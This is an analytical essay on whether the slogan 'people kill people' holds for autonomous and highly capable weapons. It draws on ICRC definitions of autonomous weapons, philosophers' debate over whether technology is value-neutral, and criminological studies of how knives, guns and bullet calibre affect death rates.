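# Do autonomy and capability make weapons more dangerous? The "people kill people" argument and military technology

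## What the slogan claims, and what autonomy and capability mean

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. In November 2026 diplomats met in Geneva to discuss rules for such weapons, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, warned that they can be "unpredictable". The Associated Press, in a report carried by WFTV (2026), contrasted this with a bullet from a gun, which follows a distinct and predictable path. A person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit. The conference ended without a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, which the ICRC (2026) regretted.

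"Guns don't kill people, people kill people" is a saying from the American debate over gun control. The idea is that a weapon is a tool, and the harm comes from whoever uses it. If that is right, it should hold for any weapon, however powerful it is and however little its user has to do after switching it on.

The etymologist Barry Popik, in *Guns don’t kill people—people kill people*, traces the saying to an Associated Press story of 31 May 1959 about television westerns and the rise in gun sales that came with them. Fred A. Roff Jr., president of the gunmaker Colt, meant it as a remark about safety. He said his company's big concern was that guns should reach only people who knew how to use them safely. By 1968 an advertiser in an Oregon newspaper was using it to oppose federal gun legislation. The saying also entered the argument over nuclear arms. A writer in David Boulton's *Voices from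 the Crowd Against the H-Bomb* had seen it on a notice in a Liverpool gunsmith's window and thought it put the matter very well. Members of the National Rifle Association (NRA), the best-known American gun-rights organisation, took it up, though the NRA never made it an official slogan. NRA Women's *4 Gun Sayings That Are Absolutely True … and 3 That Aren’t* (2026) still lists it as true, while admitting that it is a cliché and that gun owners like to repeat it after tragedies.

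### Three claims in one saying

In *Here's Why the NRA's Favorite Gun Slogan is Complete Baloney* (2016), Dennis Henigan, a critic of the gun lobby, explains why the slogan persuades. "Guns don't kill people" looks false on its own, but "people kill people" is plainly true, and its truth makes the first sentence seem true as well. But the fact that people kill doesn't settle how much the weapon contributes, who should be held responsible for the death, or what the law should do about it. People who use the slogan may be making any of three claims.

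The causal claim is that the choice of weapon makes little difference to how many people die. The blame claim is that only people are responsible for killing. The policy claim is that rules should govern users and uses, not kinds of weapon. Roff's remark in 1959 was close to the policy claim, since he wanted only competent users to have guns. The Oregon advertiser in 1968 used the slogan to argue for something stronger, that a proposed federal law should not pass.

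One of these claims can be false while the other is true. If a man kills his neighbour with a gun when a knife would only have wounded him, the causal claim is false for that attack. The attack doesn't count against the blame claim, because the attacker is no less guilty. The reverse could also happen. A future machine might deserve blame for its actions and yet kill no more people than the soldier it replaced.

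The step from blame to policy is the one people most often take without noticing. In a 1963 letter to an Omaha newspaper, which Popik reprints, a reader objected that dope and poison also do harm only when someone misuses them, and asked why, on that reasoning, anyone should control their sale. The ICRC, in its answers to common questions about military AI, makes a similar argument about weapons that attack people without a human choosing the target. It argues that armed forces could in theory use anti-personnel landmines lawfully but in practice overwhelmingly do not, and concludes that outright prohibition works better than rules of use. Anyone who accepts this argument can blame everyone who misuses landmines and still reject the policy claim.

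The policy claim also doesn't depend on death tolls alone. States banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely, through a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which they now discuss autonomous weapons. If that ban was wise, the policy claim is false for blinding lasers, even if such lasers never changed the number of dead. A ban may also be a poor idea even when a weapon raises the death toll. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons can be cheap and easy to build. A government might conclude that it could therefore never enforce a ban on them, and that it would save more lives by policing the people who use them. That government would reject the causal claim but accept the policy claim.

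### Two scales and five weapons

Weapons can advance in two ways that are easy to confuse. Capability is how much a weapon can do, which depends on its destructive power, range, accuracy, speed and endurance. Autonomy is how much a weapon does without further human decisions once someone has activated it, especially selecting and attacking targets. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on weapons and the conduct of hostilities, told AFP (2026) that people tend to associate autonomous weapons with drones, although designers can build autonomy into any kind of weapon, including a missile or a bomb.

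Capability covers several properties, and more capability does not necessarily mean more deaths. A larger warhead kills more people around the point of impact, but better accuracy may let an attacker destroy the same target with a smaller warhead.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) gives the most useful definition of autonomy, because it describes a sequence of steps. A person activates the weapon. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, weight or a radar signal. If the measurement fits a "target profile", which is a general description of the kind of thing to attack (the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle, for instance), the weapon applies force. This does not require artificial intelligence. Air-defence systems generally run on simple fixed rules, and a mine needs no software at all. A missile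 that steers itself or stays locked on to its target is automated, but it is not an autonomous weapon if a person chose the target.

The five weapons in the table show how widely a weapon's ratings for autonomy and capability can differ. The ratings are rough and apply to each weapon in its usual form.

| Weapon | Capability | Autonomy | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle | Low | None | Each target and each shot |
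| Anti-personnel mine | Low, apart from long endurance | High, usually with no supervision | Where to lay it |
| Ship missile defence | Moderate: very fast, but short-ranged | High, with supervision | When to switch it on, and whether to interrupt it |
| Loitering munition | Moderate | Low to high, depending on the model and mode | Either the target itself, or only an area and a type of target |
| Crewed nuclear bomber | Extreme | Very low | The target and the moment of release |

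A crewed nuclear bomber can destroy a city, but its crew flies it and releases the bomb over a target that other people chose. The anti-personnel mine is nearly the opposite. Gisel calls it an old form of autonomous weapon because whoever lays it cannot know whether a combatant or a civilian will step on it. The harm mines did to civilians led states to write treaties against them.

A warship's missile defence is as autonomous as a mine, in the sense that it detects a threat and fires without waiting for approval. The crew only supervise the system, because missiles arrive too fast for them to approve each shot. Gisel thinks the risk to civilians is limited in this case, because the system works on the high seas against missiles with a recognisable signature. A loitering munition flies over an area searching for a target and then dives onto it. Some can find an enemy radar and attack it without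 an operator's approval, and Gisel worries that the radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use. The ICRC counts only certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons, since others leave the choice of target to an operator.

News reports often use the term more narrowly. In August 2026, Reuters reported in *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Straits Times) that some armed forces already had fully autonomous weapons, such as anti-missile systems on warships, but that nobody was known to have used such weapons against human targets. That can be true only if the definition excludes mines, which the ICRC's definition counts as autonomous weapons with human targets.

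Autonomy and capability are separate scales, so evidence about one is weak evidence about the other. If bigger bombs kill more people, that does not show that letting sensors select targets will also kill more. Mines lie still and carry a small charge, so their record is an uncertain guide to a weapon that has a mine's autonomy and also flies. Gisel is most concerned about weapons like this, which go out looking for targets.

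### What the user does not know

In *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, Neil Davison, a scientific adviser at the ICRC, writes that autonomous weapons differ from others because the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, rather than the user. Peter Maurer, in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a speech he gave as ICRC president, asked his audience to imagine a sensor that responds to civilian buses because they are shaped much like soldiers' transport vehicles. The weapon then strikes buses over a wide area, and its user cannot stop it. The user in this example chose to activate a weapon with a certain target profile in a certain area, but nobody chose to strike a bus.

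In a March paper, the ICRC (2026) held that the user "cannot determine in advance" who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an ICRC advocacy paper written ahead of the November conference, says that users "likely will not know". The softer wording fits the five weapons better. Officers who switch on a ship's missile defence in open water do not know which missile it will hit or at what second, but they know nearly everything else that matters. A soldier who lays mines along a footpath knows very little about who will come down it. How much the user knows depends on how narrow the target profile is, how large an area the weapon covers, how long it stays active, and who else is nearby. Time matters even when the profile is a good one, as Gisel points out, because a combatant may surrender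 or be wounded after the user activates the weapon and before it fires.

The ICRC uses "unpredictable" in a narrower sense, for weapons whose functioning and effects a human user cannot understand, predict and explain, for example because machine learning has made their workings opaque. It wants states to prohibit these weapons. A mine is not unpredictable in this sense, because everyone who lays one knows that a person's weight will set it off, though not whose. The user of a weapon with an opaque target-recognition system would be unsure both who the victim will be and how the weapon recognizes its targets.

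A remotely piloted drone need not involve either kind of doubt. Its operator may be very far from the target but, as Anews explains, may still make all the decisions about targeting and the use of force. In this respect, the drone is more like a rifle than a mine.

Decision-support systems, which propose targets or actions that a person must approve, are harder to classify. Because a person decides, the ICRC does not class them as autonomous weapons. It says careful use could bring benefits, such as faster collection of information about where civilians are. It also warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which is strongest under time pressure. An officer who approves every proposal within seconds has formally made a decision but may have exercised little judgment. Outsiders may be unable to tell how much judgment went into a given strike,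 because the public record does not always show how far people were involved.

The ICRC insists that a human always makes the decision to launch an attack, even with an autonomous weapon, and it objects to saying that the machine "decides". So in a sense people kill people with autonomous weapons too. But a person with a rifle decides to shoot at someone, whereas a person who activates an autonomous weapon decides that it will attack anything matching a description within some area and period. One such decision can lead to no attacks or to hundreds.

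### An identity for counting deaths

That suggests counting decisions and attacks separately. Call one attack by one weapon on one target an engagement. Then, for any weapon over any period:

**deaths = decisions to use force × engagements per decision × deaths per engagement**

This is true by definition and doesn't model war. If people make *N* decisions that lead to *E* engagements and *D* deaths, then *D* = *N* × (*E*/*N*) × (*D*/*E*), because *N* and *E* cancel.

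Deaths can be calculated by multiplying the number of decisions, the engagements per decision, and the deaths per engagement, as some invented figures show. Soldiers with rifles decide 1,000 times to fire at someone, each decision leads to one engagement, and one engagement in five kills one person: 1,000 × 1 × 0.2 = 200 deaths. A commander orders a minefield, 400 of the mines go off, and half the explosions kill one person each: 1 × 400 × 0.5 = 200 deaths. A bomber crew drops one nuclear weapon on a city: 1 × 1 × 100,000 = 100,000 deaths. The rifles' toll comes from the number of decisions, the minefield's from engagements per decision, and the bomb's from deaths per engagement. Greater autonomy most directly affects engagements per decision, and greater destructive power most directly affects deaths per engagement.

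The result depends on what counts as a decision. If 1,000 mines were laid in that field and laying each one counts as a separate decision, the same 200 deaths become 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5, and the mine looks much more like the rifle. Either way of counting is legitimate, but a comparison between two weapons is fair only if it counts decisions at the same level of command for both.

The factors can also influence one another. A more accurate weapon may lower deaths per engagement and thereby make a government more willing to use force, which raises the number of decisions. An attack may provoke the enemy to respond, and the enemy's decisions and engagements must then be counted too. Doubling the engagements per decision doubles the deaths only if the other two factors stay the same, which the identity does not guarantee.

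Averages also hide rare disasters. A thousand engagements that kill one person each have the same average as 999 that kill nobody and one that kills a thousand. Worse, a disaster may be missing from the record because it hasn't happened yet. Suppose that in each engagement a weapon has a one in 10,000 chance of an error that kills 5,000 people. That risk adds half a death to the expected toll of every engagement. Yet after 1,000 engagements there is about a 90 percent chance that the error has never happened, in which case the observed average leaves out that risk.

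## The philosophical argument that tools are neutral

Counting deaths this way doesn't settle whether a weapon can itself be good or bad. Many engineers and gun owners would say it cannot. Philosophers call this view the value-neutrality thesis. It holds that artefacts carry no values and that only their uses can be good or bad. Someone can use the same knife to commit murder or to peel an orange for a starving person. Most philosophers of technology reject the thesis. Boaz Miller argues against it in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?*, but acknowledges that it is still common among the public and people who develop technology.

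If the thesis is true, it directly supports the blame claim, because there is nothing in a weapon to blame. It also somewhat supports the policy claim, since a government that thinks weapons are not at fault will look for the fault in their users. It doesn't directly support the causal claim, which is about the number of deaths.

### Pitt's case for neutrality

The philosopher Joseph Pitt published the fullest defence of the thesis in 2014, in a chapter called "Guns don't kill, people kill". Miller reconstructs it as two premises and a conclusion:

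1. If artefacts hold values in any sense that matters, people must be able to identify those values empirically from the artefacts.
2. People cannot identify values from artefacts in this way.
3. Therefore artefacts hold no values, or hold them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt supports the second premise mainly with a challenge about a bridge. In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that Robert Moses, the New York planner, had deliberately built the overpasses on Long Island's parkways too low for buses, which kept out Black New Yorkers who relied on public transport to reach the beaches. Historians dispute the story, and Miller accepts it only for the sake of argument. Pitt asks his readers to point to the value in the engineering drawing of such an overpass. They can point to the number for the clearance, but the drawing also gives the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled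 way to call one number a value and the other plain engineering. He finds no value in the finished bridge either, only bricks, stones and pavement, and he asks what colour the values are and how much they weigh. One could raise the same challenge about a rifle, since its drawings give the calibre and barrel length but nothing that could be identified as cruelty.

Pitt has two other reasons for the second premise. First, people see different values in the same object. The president of Virginia Tech may see prestige in the university's football stadium, while a player sees a route to a professional career, and Pitt asks whose values the stadium is supposed to hold. Second, plans can backfire. If bus makers had responded to Moses's bridges by selling lower buses, the bridges would not have kept anyone from the beach.

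The word "trivial" in the conclusion allows for the obvious fact that engineers make value judgements. Suppose they can cast a concrete ceiling by a proven method or by a much cheaper one. How sure they need to be that the cheaper method is safe depends on how much they care about safety and money, so their values affect the ceiling they build. Pitt accepts this, but he thinks the same is true of human decisions generally, so it shows nothing special about technology.

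Pitt also distrusts the motives for rejecting neutrality. He thinks rejecting neutrality lets people blame machines for what they chose to do. "You can't blame the machine", he writes, and he takes this to be the truth in the bumper sticker about guns. This blame claim is a sensible warning about excuses, but it isn't evidence for neutrality, because people can use a true belief as an excuse as easily as a false one.

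### Miller's replies

Critics of neutrality have to show that a technology's design gives good reason to expect its effects to align with some value. Pitt's challenge about colours and weights would refute the view that values are physical parts, but *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) points out that nobody in the debate holds that view.

Miller rejects both premises. Against the first, he argues that Pitt confuses whether a value is present with whether anyone can detect it. He traces the confusion partly to Pitt's definition of a value as an endorsement of a preferred state of affairs that motivates people to act. If a value has to motivate someone, it is natural to suppose that this person must be able to recognise it. Miller objects that this definition comes close to settling the debate in advance, since it is hard to see how steel or concrete could contain an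 endorsement. He prefers to define a value as anything that serves as a basis for telling states of affairs apart and ranking some above others. He also denies that values must motivate. A blind woman may value excellence in archery and collect mementos of great archers, but her inability to recognise a good archer does not make the archer any less excellent.

Miller thinks that values in technology often work because people don't notice them. People would probably have opposed an open rule against Black visitors to the beaches, but a low bridge attracted little attention.

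Miller rejects the second premise because people do identify values in artefacts, by fairly ordinary means. The design documents for a computer game that teaches girls to program listed gender equity as a guiding value. Where no such document exists, an investigator can ask why a feature is there, as Winner did when he wondered why the overpasses were so low. Pitt might object that this is reasoning and not observation, but Miller answers that scientists also need theory to observe anything of interest. Without theory, J. J. Thomson's discovery of the electron is little more than a report of water drops behaving strangely near charged plates. Sybren Heyndels (2023), in *Technology and Neutrality*, argues similarly that we cannot describe an artefact as an artefact in purely physical terms, without the concepts of function and intention. A list of a rifle's dimensions doesn't even include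 that the rifle is for shooting, so it isn't very significant that the list also leaves out cruelty.

Miller compares the stadium with money. A five-dollar bill is worth five dollars because people share a belief about it, but it keeps its value even if one person stops believing. The physical object also limits what people can plausibly see in it, so nobody would take a dozen dingy bleachers for a symbol of the university's prestige. He says the lower buses show at most that consequences are fallible evidence of an artefact's values.

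### A test, and three weapons

Miller also offers a positive test, which he calls the Values-Principle. An artefact embodies the values that go with a function if the function is value-laden, the artefact needs certain physical features to perform it effectively, and nothing else reasonably justifies those features. Passing the test is sufficient but not necessary, so an artefact that fails it may still embody values.

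The clearest case in his paper comes from the philosopher Eric Katz, who studied the furnaces in the Nazi death camps. They had more chambers than ordinary crematorium furnaces, to speed up cremation, had no ornament, and did not keep the ashes of different bodies apart. It is very hard to think of an innocent reason for building such a furnace.

Most cases are less clear, and people usually disagree about what counts as a reasonable justification. Miller interprets the bars that divide city benches into single seats as a way to stop homeless people from sleeping there. A city council might reply that the bars help elderly people stand up. Someone has to judge whether this is the real reason, or a good enough one, and Pitt could say that the values come from the person making that judgment.

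Miller does not apply his test to ordinary weapons. The verdicts below on a hunting rifle, a blinding laser and a face-matching drone extend his principle to cases he does not discuss.

The test does not settle whether a hunting rifle embodies values about killing people. Killing people is a value-laden function that the rifle can perform, but a hunter needs the same barrel, sight and cartridge to kill a deer, so these features have another reasonable justification. If we take hunting itself as the function, a vegetarian would probably call that value-laden too, and then the rifle embodies whatever values go with killing animals for food or sport.

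A laser's makers might choose its wavelength and power so that it permanently blinds anyone looking towards it. If those features serve no other purpose, the laser passes the test. A laser rangefinder that might also injure an eye does not pass, because an army has another good reason to want its beam. Passing the test does not show that the blinding laser is worse than a rifle. Miller's "values" can be good or bad, and an officer could argue that blinding enemy soldiers is kinder than killing them.

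The face-matching drone is the most complicated of the three. This hypothetical small drone carries an explosive charge, compares the faces in its camera image with a stored list, and explodes beside a match. The rotors, the camera and the matching software all have peaceful uses, but the connection between the software and the charge has no other reasonable justification. So the assembled weapon passes the test even though most of its parts would fail it. If its designers chose face-matching to spare bystanders, the drone also embodies some concern for them along with the intention to kill.

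Pitt's demand to be shown the value is also easier to meet with the drone than with a rifle. One can point to the drone's target profile, a stored list of faces that separates the people it will attack from those it will not. This criterion is close to what Miller means by a value. With a rifle, it exists only in the shooter's head. Pitt could reply that the profile is just more numbers, and that a person chose them. He would have a point, particularly if the user can load a new list in a minute, because then the values in the profile belong more to the user than to the manufacturer. Still, autonomy seems to make neutrality harder to defend in this respect.

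A profile might also contain a ranking that nobody intended. Miller describes an HP camera that tracked a white woman's face but not a Black man's, and he asks what would happen if a self-driving car had the same fault. He says the camera does not fall under his principle, though he thinks the fault may reveal its makers' tacit judgements about their users. In the drone, a fault like this could lead to more mistaken killings in one group than in another.

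### Durability and the maker's excuse

Even if Miller is right so far, Pitt can still reply that artefacts hold values only trivially, as all products of human decisions do. Miller's answer is that artefacts last. Racial segregation was widespread in America when Moses built his bridges. The country has since moved a long way from it, but the bridges stayed low. Old technology can be extremely difficult to replace, partly because the people who understood it have gone. Miller notes that in 2016 computers from the 1970s, running on eight-inch floppy disks, still controlled the American nuclear arsenal. Anti-personnel mines would be an even better example. A commander mines a field so that nobody will cross it, and the mines can still injure or kill people who try after the war is over and everyone who agreed with the decision has gone home.

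Durability is a good reason to examine design decisions more closely than most others, but it is less clear that a design embodies values because it lasts. A landslide can block a road for decades, and nobody thinks it embodies a value. A defender of neutrality could say that Moses left behind an obstacle but not his values. To distinguish the bridges from the landslide, Miller would have to return to his test and point out that Moses, on Winner's account, chose their height for a reason.

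Miller replies that the claim of neutrality also provides excuses. Arms manufacturers and dealers disclaim responsibility for what their customers do by saying that they merely supply neutral tools. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, presented himself at Nuremberg as concerned only with technical matters. He later admitted that he had exploited his technicians' devotion to their work, and that the apparent moral neutrality of technology had left them without scruples.

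So a gunman can blame the gun and a gunmaker can blame the gunman, but neither excuse shows whether tools are neutral. Miller wants to hold designers and manufacturers responsible as well as users. Since designers and manufacturers are also people, someone could accept everything he says about arms makers and still accept the blame claim, that only people, never weapons, are responsible for killing.

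Miller thinks the dispute affects what engineers may build. If death-camp furnaces are neutral, an engineer asked to build them should weigh their possible good uses against the bad ones. If they embody evil, the engineer should not build them, whatever the benefits, just as we do not weigh the economic gains from slavery against its wrongs. Defenders of neutrality can say that engineers should still refuse, because they should expect people to use the furnaces for murder. Miller considers this a weaker reason, since benefits could in principle outweigh it. The difference matters most for objects with no decent use. Most weapons have some lawful use, so both sides would probably weigh the consequences of building them.

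### The gun and the person holding it

Unlike Miller, Peter-Paul Verbeek (2008), in *Morality in Design*, looks at what happens to people when they use a technology. Building on the work of Bruno Latour and Don Ihde, he argues that technologies "mediate" between people and the world, shaping how people act and what they perceive. A speed bump, for example, affects how fast people drive. An ultrasound scan can show expectant parents a possible defect, and they then have to decide what to do about it. The parents still make that decision themselves, but they might not have faced it without the scan. Seeing the fetus can also strengthen their attachment to it.

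Verbeek thinks guns work in the same way. A gun turns the person holding it into a potential gunman and their adversary into a potential victim, so it changes the situation before anyone fires. When someone is shot, he says, we should locate agency in the combination of gun and shooter, not in either one alone. He doesn't think guns have intentions of their own, at least in the usual sense. He says that artefacts lack consciousness, cannot deliberately do anything and are not free, and that human responsibility remains important.

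Opponents of gun control can accept a good deal of this. According to FutureLearn's account of Latour, they would concede that the gun matters when someone is shot, but argue that it is only one of several means to the same end, though an efficient one. This is a moderate form of the causal claim. Verbeek, by contrast, believes that fewer fights would end in murder in a society without guns, but he gives no figures, and a philosophical analysis of holding a gun could not establish this.

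Miller agrees with Verbeek's conclusion but worries about the evidence, because people experience the same technology differently. He carried an M-16 for about three years of compulsory military service in a non-combat role, and it felt to him like a heavy broomstick. Geoffrey Canada, who grew up in the South Bronx, wrote that carrying a gun as a teenager was like becoming a superhero, and that he knew he would pull the trigger sooner or later if he kept carrying it. Miller asks which experience is more valid, and how people who have never carried a gun are supposed to judge.

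Verbeek's own paper contains a reply to this. He says that mediation arises from the interaction of designers, users and the technology, and is not an intrinsic quality of the technology. A conscript with an army rifle and a teenager with a gun on a dangerous street are in very different situations, so it is not surprising that they felt differently. But this reply reduces "a gun changes the person holding it" to a claim about some people in some circumstances, and someone has to find out how many and which. Michael Klenk (2020), in *How Do Technological Artefacts Embody Moral Values?*, argues that artefacts embody values because they make certain actions more likely in given circumstances. This version is easier to test, because researchers can measure whether an action becomes more likely. It also doesn't depend on the designers' intentions. If it did, Klenk argues, the values would be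 hard to know and unable to change.

The idea of a combined agent also complicates the policy claim. A government that wants to regulate uses rather than weapons has to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, a paper on synthetic biology, draws on work by Brian Rappert, who found that this is very hard to do in practice for military technologies. *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* favours judging by context, which includes the users, the intended use, and everyone with a direct or indirect stake. The judgement may also change when a defence company acquires something that a publicly funded laboratory developed. Regulating uses is therefore not as simple as the slogan suggests, though this doesn't prove that rules on weapons are better.

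### Decent people and bad results

David Morrow (2013), in *When Technologies Makes Good People Do Bad Things*, formulates the neutrality thesis as a claim about who is at fault when things go badly, leaving aside whether artefacts contain values. On this view, a new technology can have bad effects on balance only if people have "vicious" preferences about its use or decent people use it in ignorance. A preference is vicious if merely having it deserves condemnation, as with a wish to see an innocent person harmed. All other preferences count as minimally decent, including those that come from common failings such as impatience. Good effects likewise require decent preferences or ignorance on the part of vicious people.

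The argument for this version is that technology is not at fault for bad results, because it affects the world only when people use it or react to its possible use. If a user knowingly brings about a bad result, we should condemn the user's preferences. If the user did not know, we should attribute the result to ignorance, as with thalidomide, the anti-nausea drug with disastrous side effects.

Morrow says that even the Nazi gas chambers might be neutral on this definition, because nobody would have built them without vicious preferences. Miller concludes that the death camps were not neutral. They disagree less than it appears, since Miller is asking what values the camps embody and Morrow is asking what their effects should be traced to. People who argue about whether guns are neutral may also be answering different questions.

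The ignorance clause causes trouble when applied to autonomous weapons. The Red Cross has warned that users of such weapons probably will not know exactly what they will strike. If any ignorance satisfies the clause, almost every mistaken strike can be attributed to the user's ignorance, and the weapon counts as neutral however badly it performs. A commentary on Morrow from IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, raises the general worry that the clause makes neutrality too easy to establish. Its author would count only blameworthy ignorance. That restriction leads to the separate dispute over who is responsible for what autonomous weapons do.

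Morrow himself thinks the thesis is false and argues against it with a simple economic model. A new technology lowers the cost of achieving some goal, in time and effort as well as money, so people may choose differently even if their preferences stay the same. His example is Iris, a theatre lover who lives three hours from New York. To add invented figures, suppose a Broadway show is worth 10 to her, a local show is worth 5, and each hour of travel subtracts 1. With six hours of travel, Broadway is worth 4, so she goes to the local theatre. If a fast train cuts the round trip to two hours, Broadway is worth 8 and she goes there instead, though the train has neither forced her nor changed her tastes.

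Nothing bad happens to Iris, but things can go wrong when an action becomes easier and many people respond at once. Morrow's main example is fishing. Suppose ten boats share a fishery. A boat that takes more than its share does 10 units of damage to future catches, split equally so that each boat loses 1. With traditional gear, the extra fish take so much work that the boat gains only half a unit, so overfishing leaves it worse off. With industrial gear, it gains 5, so each boat is 4 units better off if it overfishes, whatever the others do. But when all ten overfish, each gains 5 and loses 10, leaving everyone 5 units worse off than before the new gear. If a single boat went back to its fair share while the others kept overfishing, it would lose 9 units instead of 5.

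The owners of these boats need not be cruel or ignorant. They can all see what is happening, but none can stop it alone. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Morrow includes nuclear weapons as a classic case. Any country could become a great power by building them if no other country had them, but arsenals on all sides raise the risk of annihilation. In Morrow's second kind of case, which is less important for weapons, people give up larger future benefits for smaller immediate ones. Television, for example, makes an idle evening more attractive than learning an instrument.

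Someone might object that the boat owners' selfishness is a vice after all. Morrow gives two answers. First, morality does not require constant sacrifice, especially when one person's sacrifice would achieve almost nothing. He adds in a note that it may be acceptable, within limits, to put one's own family or country first even when others lose more than one's family or country gains. Many people would say the same of a soldier or a defence minister. Second, even if these preferences deserve condemnation, nearly everyone has them. Saying that technology would be harmless among saints is like blaming the harm from a toxic insecticide on human susceptibility to poison.

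The IEET commentary accepts Morrow's argument only in part. It holds that a fisherman who understands the problem and overfishes anyway deserves some blame, because knowledge matters in judging people. This seems right, but it does not fully defend the neutrality thesis, because the small amount of blame each owner bears is hard to reconcile with the collapse of a whole fishery. The commentary also notes that lower costs can be good. Cheap monitoring makes agreements easier to enforce, which helps with the problems that worry Morrow.

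Most shootings are unlike overfishing, because the shooter often wants to hurt someone. Morrow sketches an extension of his model for people who have some bad preferences but also a conscience. They do wrong when the gain is greater than the effort and risk of the act plus the penalty of a bad conscience. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an angry man would gain 6 from hurting a rival, that the effort and risk of using his fists count for 4, and that his conscience counts for 3. Then 6 − 4 − 3 = −1, and he doesn't attack. If a gun lowers the effort and risk to 1, the result is 6 − 1 − 3 = 2, and he attacks. His preferences are the same in both cases and he is to blame for the attack, but he wouldn't have attacked without the gun. So the blame claim can be true of a killing while the causal claim is false. The model doesn't settle the factual question of whether guns lower the effort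 and risk enough to matter.

Morrow does not think that rejecting neutrality settles policy. It is very hard to predict what a technology will do decades later in combination with others, and the threat of punishment for unforeseen results could deter useful inventions. He considers these serious but not decisive reasons to leave research mostly free.

### What neutrality leaves open

Wayne Iba (2014), in *All Technology is Value-neutral, but Not Always Beneficial*, accepts the thesis but still thinks technology can do harm. He pictures the world as a set of possible situations, connected by actions that lead from one to another. A new technology adds or removes a connection, as when a tunnel opens a direct route between two towns. He holds that the connection has no value in itself, but that people may take it to a worse situation. He would reconsider if advanced AI systems came to make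 value judgements of their own, which is far more than a mine or a radar-seeking munition does.

A neutral tool can still raise the death toll. Every feature of a cheap drone designed for wedding photography has a peaceful justification, and by Miller's test the drone does not embody violence. But if fighters can attach grenades to it and reach people they could not otherwise reach, more people may die.

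A weapon that embodies killing can still reduce the number of deaths. Suppose a government uses the face-matching drone, which passes Miller's test, in place of a bomb that would have killed the target and nine other people. Deaths per attack fall from ten to one. If the government makes the same number of attacks, total deaths fall by 90%. If it finds the drone so convenient that it makes more than ten times as many attacks, total deaths rise. Knowing which values the drone embodies doesn't help predict how many attacks the government will make.

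## Does the weapon change how many people die? Evidence from firearms

Researchers have studied the effect of weapons on death tolls most closely with guns, where the slogan began. People who defend the causal claim, that the choice of weapon makes little difference to how many people die, usually rely on the substitution hypothesis. It holds that someone who wants to kill and has no gun will kill with something else. The criminologist Marvin Wolfgang gave an early version in *Patterns in Criminal Homicide* (1958), his study of killings in Philadelphia. He thought that not having a gun would prevent few killings, because the attacker would pick another weapon. He allowed one likely exception, killings between criminals and police officers.

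### Knives and guns in Chicago

In 1968 the law professor Franklin Zimring, in *Is Gun Control Likely To Reduce Violent Killings?*, argued that similar attacks end differently with different weapons. He agreed with Wolfgang about gangland killers, who would find some dynamite if they had no guns, but he doubted that most killers were so determined. Chicago police traced 82 percent of the city's homicides in 1967 to altercations over things like money, drink and domestic life. In 54 percent, the police noted that the attacker, the victim or both had been drinking. Only 30 percent of those killed by gunshots had more than one wound, although most guns hold several rounds and an attacker set on killing would presumably have kept firing. Zimring inferred that many attackers had an "ambiguous" intention. They wanted to hurt someone or win a fight and stopped when the other person went down, so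 whether that person died depended a good deal on the weapon.

From 1965 to 1967, Chicago police recorded about 16,500 knife attacks, which killed 391 people, and about 6,400 gun attacks, which killed 777. Roughly 2.4 percent of the knife attacks and 12.2 percent of the gun attacks were fatal, so a gun attack was about five times as likely to be fatal as a knife attack.

Zimring tested whether people who use knives are less serious about killing by looking at where victims were wounded in four weeks of attacks in late 1967. About 70 percent of knife attacks wounded the victim in the head, neck or trunk, compared with 56 percent of gun attacks, so the knife attackers seemed at least as serious. He then deliberately biased the comparison against his own view by counting every gun attack as serious but only those knife attacks that left a puncture wound in a vital area. Gun attacks still killed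 two and a half times as often. He thought that removing guns from Chicago would have a "quite substantial" effect on the number of killings, but that his data could not support a more exact estimate. He did not conclude that it would prevent four-fifths of the city's gun killings, because he could not tell how many of the killers had been determined to kill from the start.

### Bullet calibre in Boston

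A gun works at a distance and lets a weak person attack a strong one, so guns and knives may be used in different kinds of attack, which makes it hard to isolate the weapon's effect on deaths. Zimring (1972), in *The Medium Is the Message*, avoided this problem by comparing guns with other guns. He found that deaths rose with calibre (roughly the width of the bullet), although the fatal and non-fatal shootings were otherwise very similar.

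Anthony Braga and Philip Cook (2018), in *The Association of Firearm Caliber With Likelihood of Death From Gunshot Injury*, repeated his analysis with better data. They took the 221 gun homicides that Boston police knew of from 2010 to 2014 and a random sample of 300 survivors from the 1,012 non-fatal criminal shootings in the same period. After a few exclusions, they had 220 people who died and 291 who lived. They knew the calibre in 367 of these cases and sorted the guns into small (.22, .25 and .32), medium (.38, .380 and 9 mm) and large (such as .357 Magnum, .40 and .45).

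The odds of death were 2.25 times as high for victims shot with medium-calibre guns as for those shot with small-calibre guns (95 percent confidence interval 1.37 to 3.70), and 4.54 times as high for those shot with large-calibre guns (2.37 to 8.70). These estimates adjust for the victim's sex, race, age and criminal record, the police district, and whether the shooting happened indoors. Odds are deaths divided by survivals, so the risk of death rises by less than the odds do. If one in ten victims of small-calibre shootings died, about one in five would die with medium calibres and one in three with large.

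Braga and Cook then used their model to estimate that gun homicides would have been 39.5 percent lower if every gun had been small and everything else had stayed the same. The exact figure depends on the model. The raw counts, with the sampled survivors weighted back up to their real number, give a reduction of about a third.

Calibre is a good test because the power of the weapon varies while the kind of attack stays much the same. If determined killers chose bigger guns, we would expect large-calibre shootings to differ in other ways, such as more shots, more hits to the head or different motives. Braga and Cook looked for such differences and found none that were statistically significant. Shooters seem to have used whatever gun they had, which would make calibre almost random.

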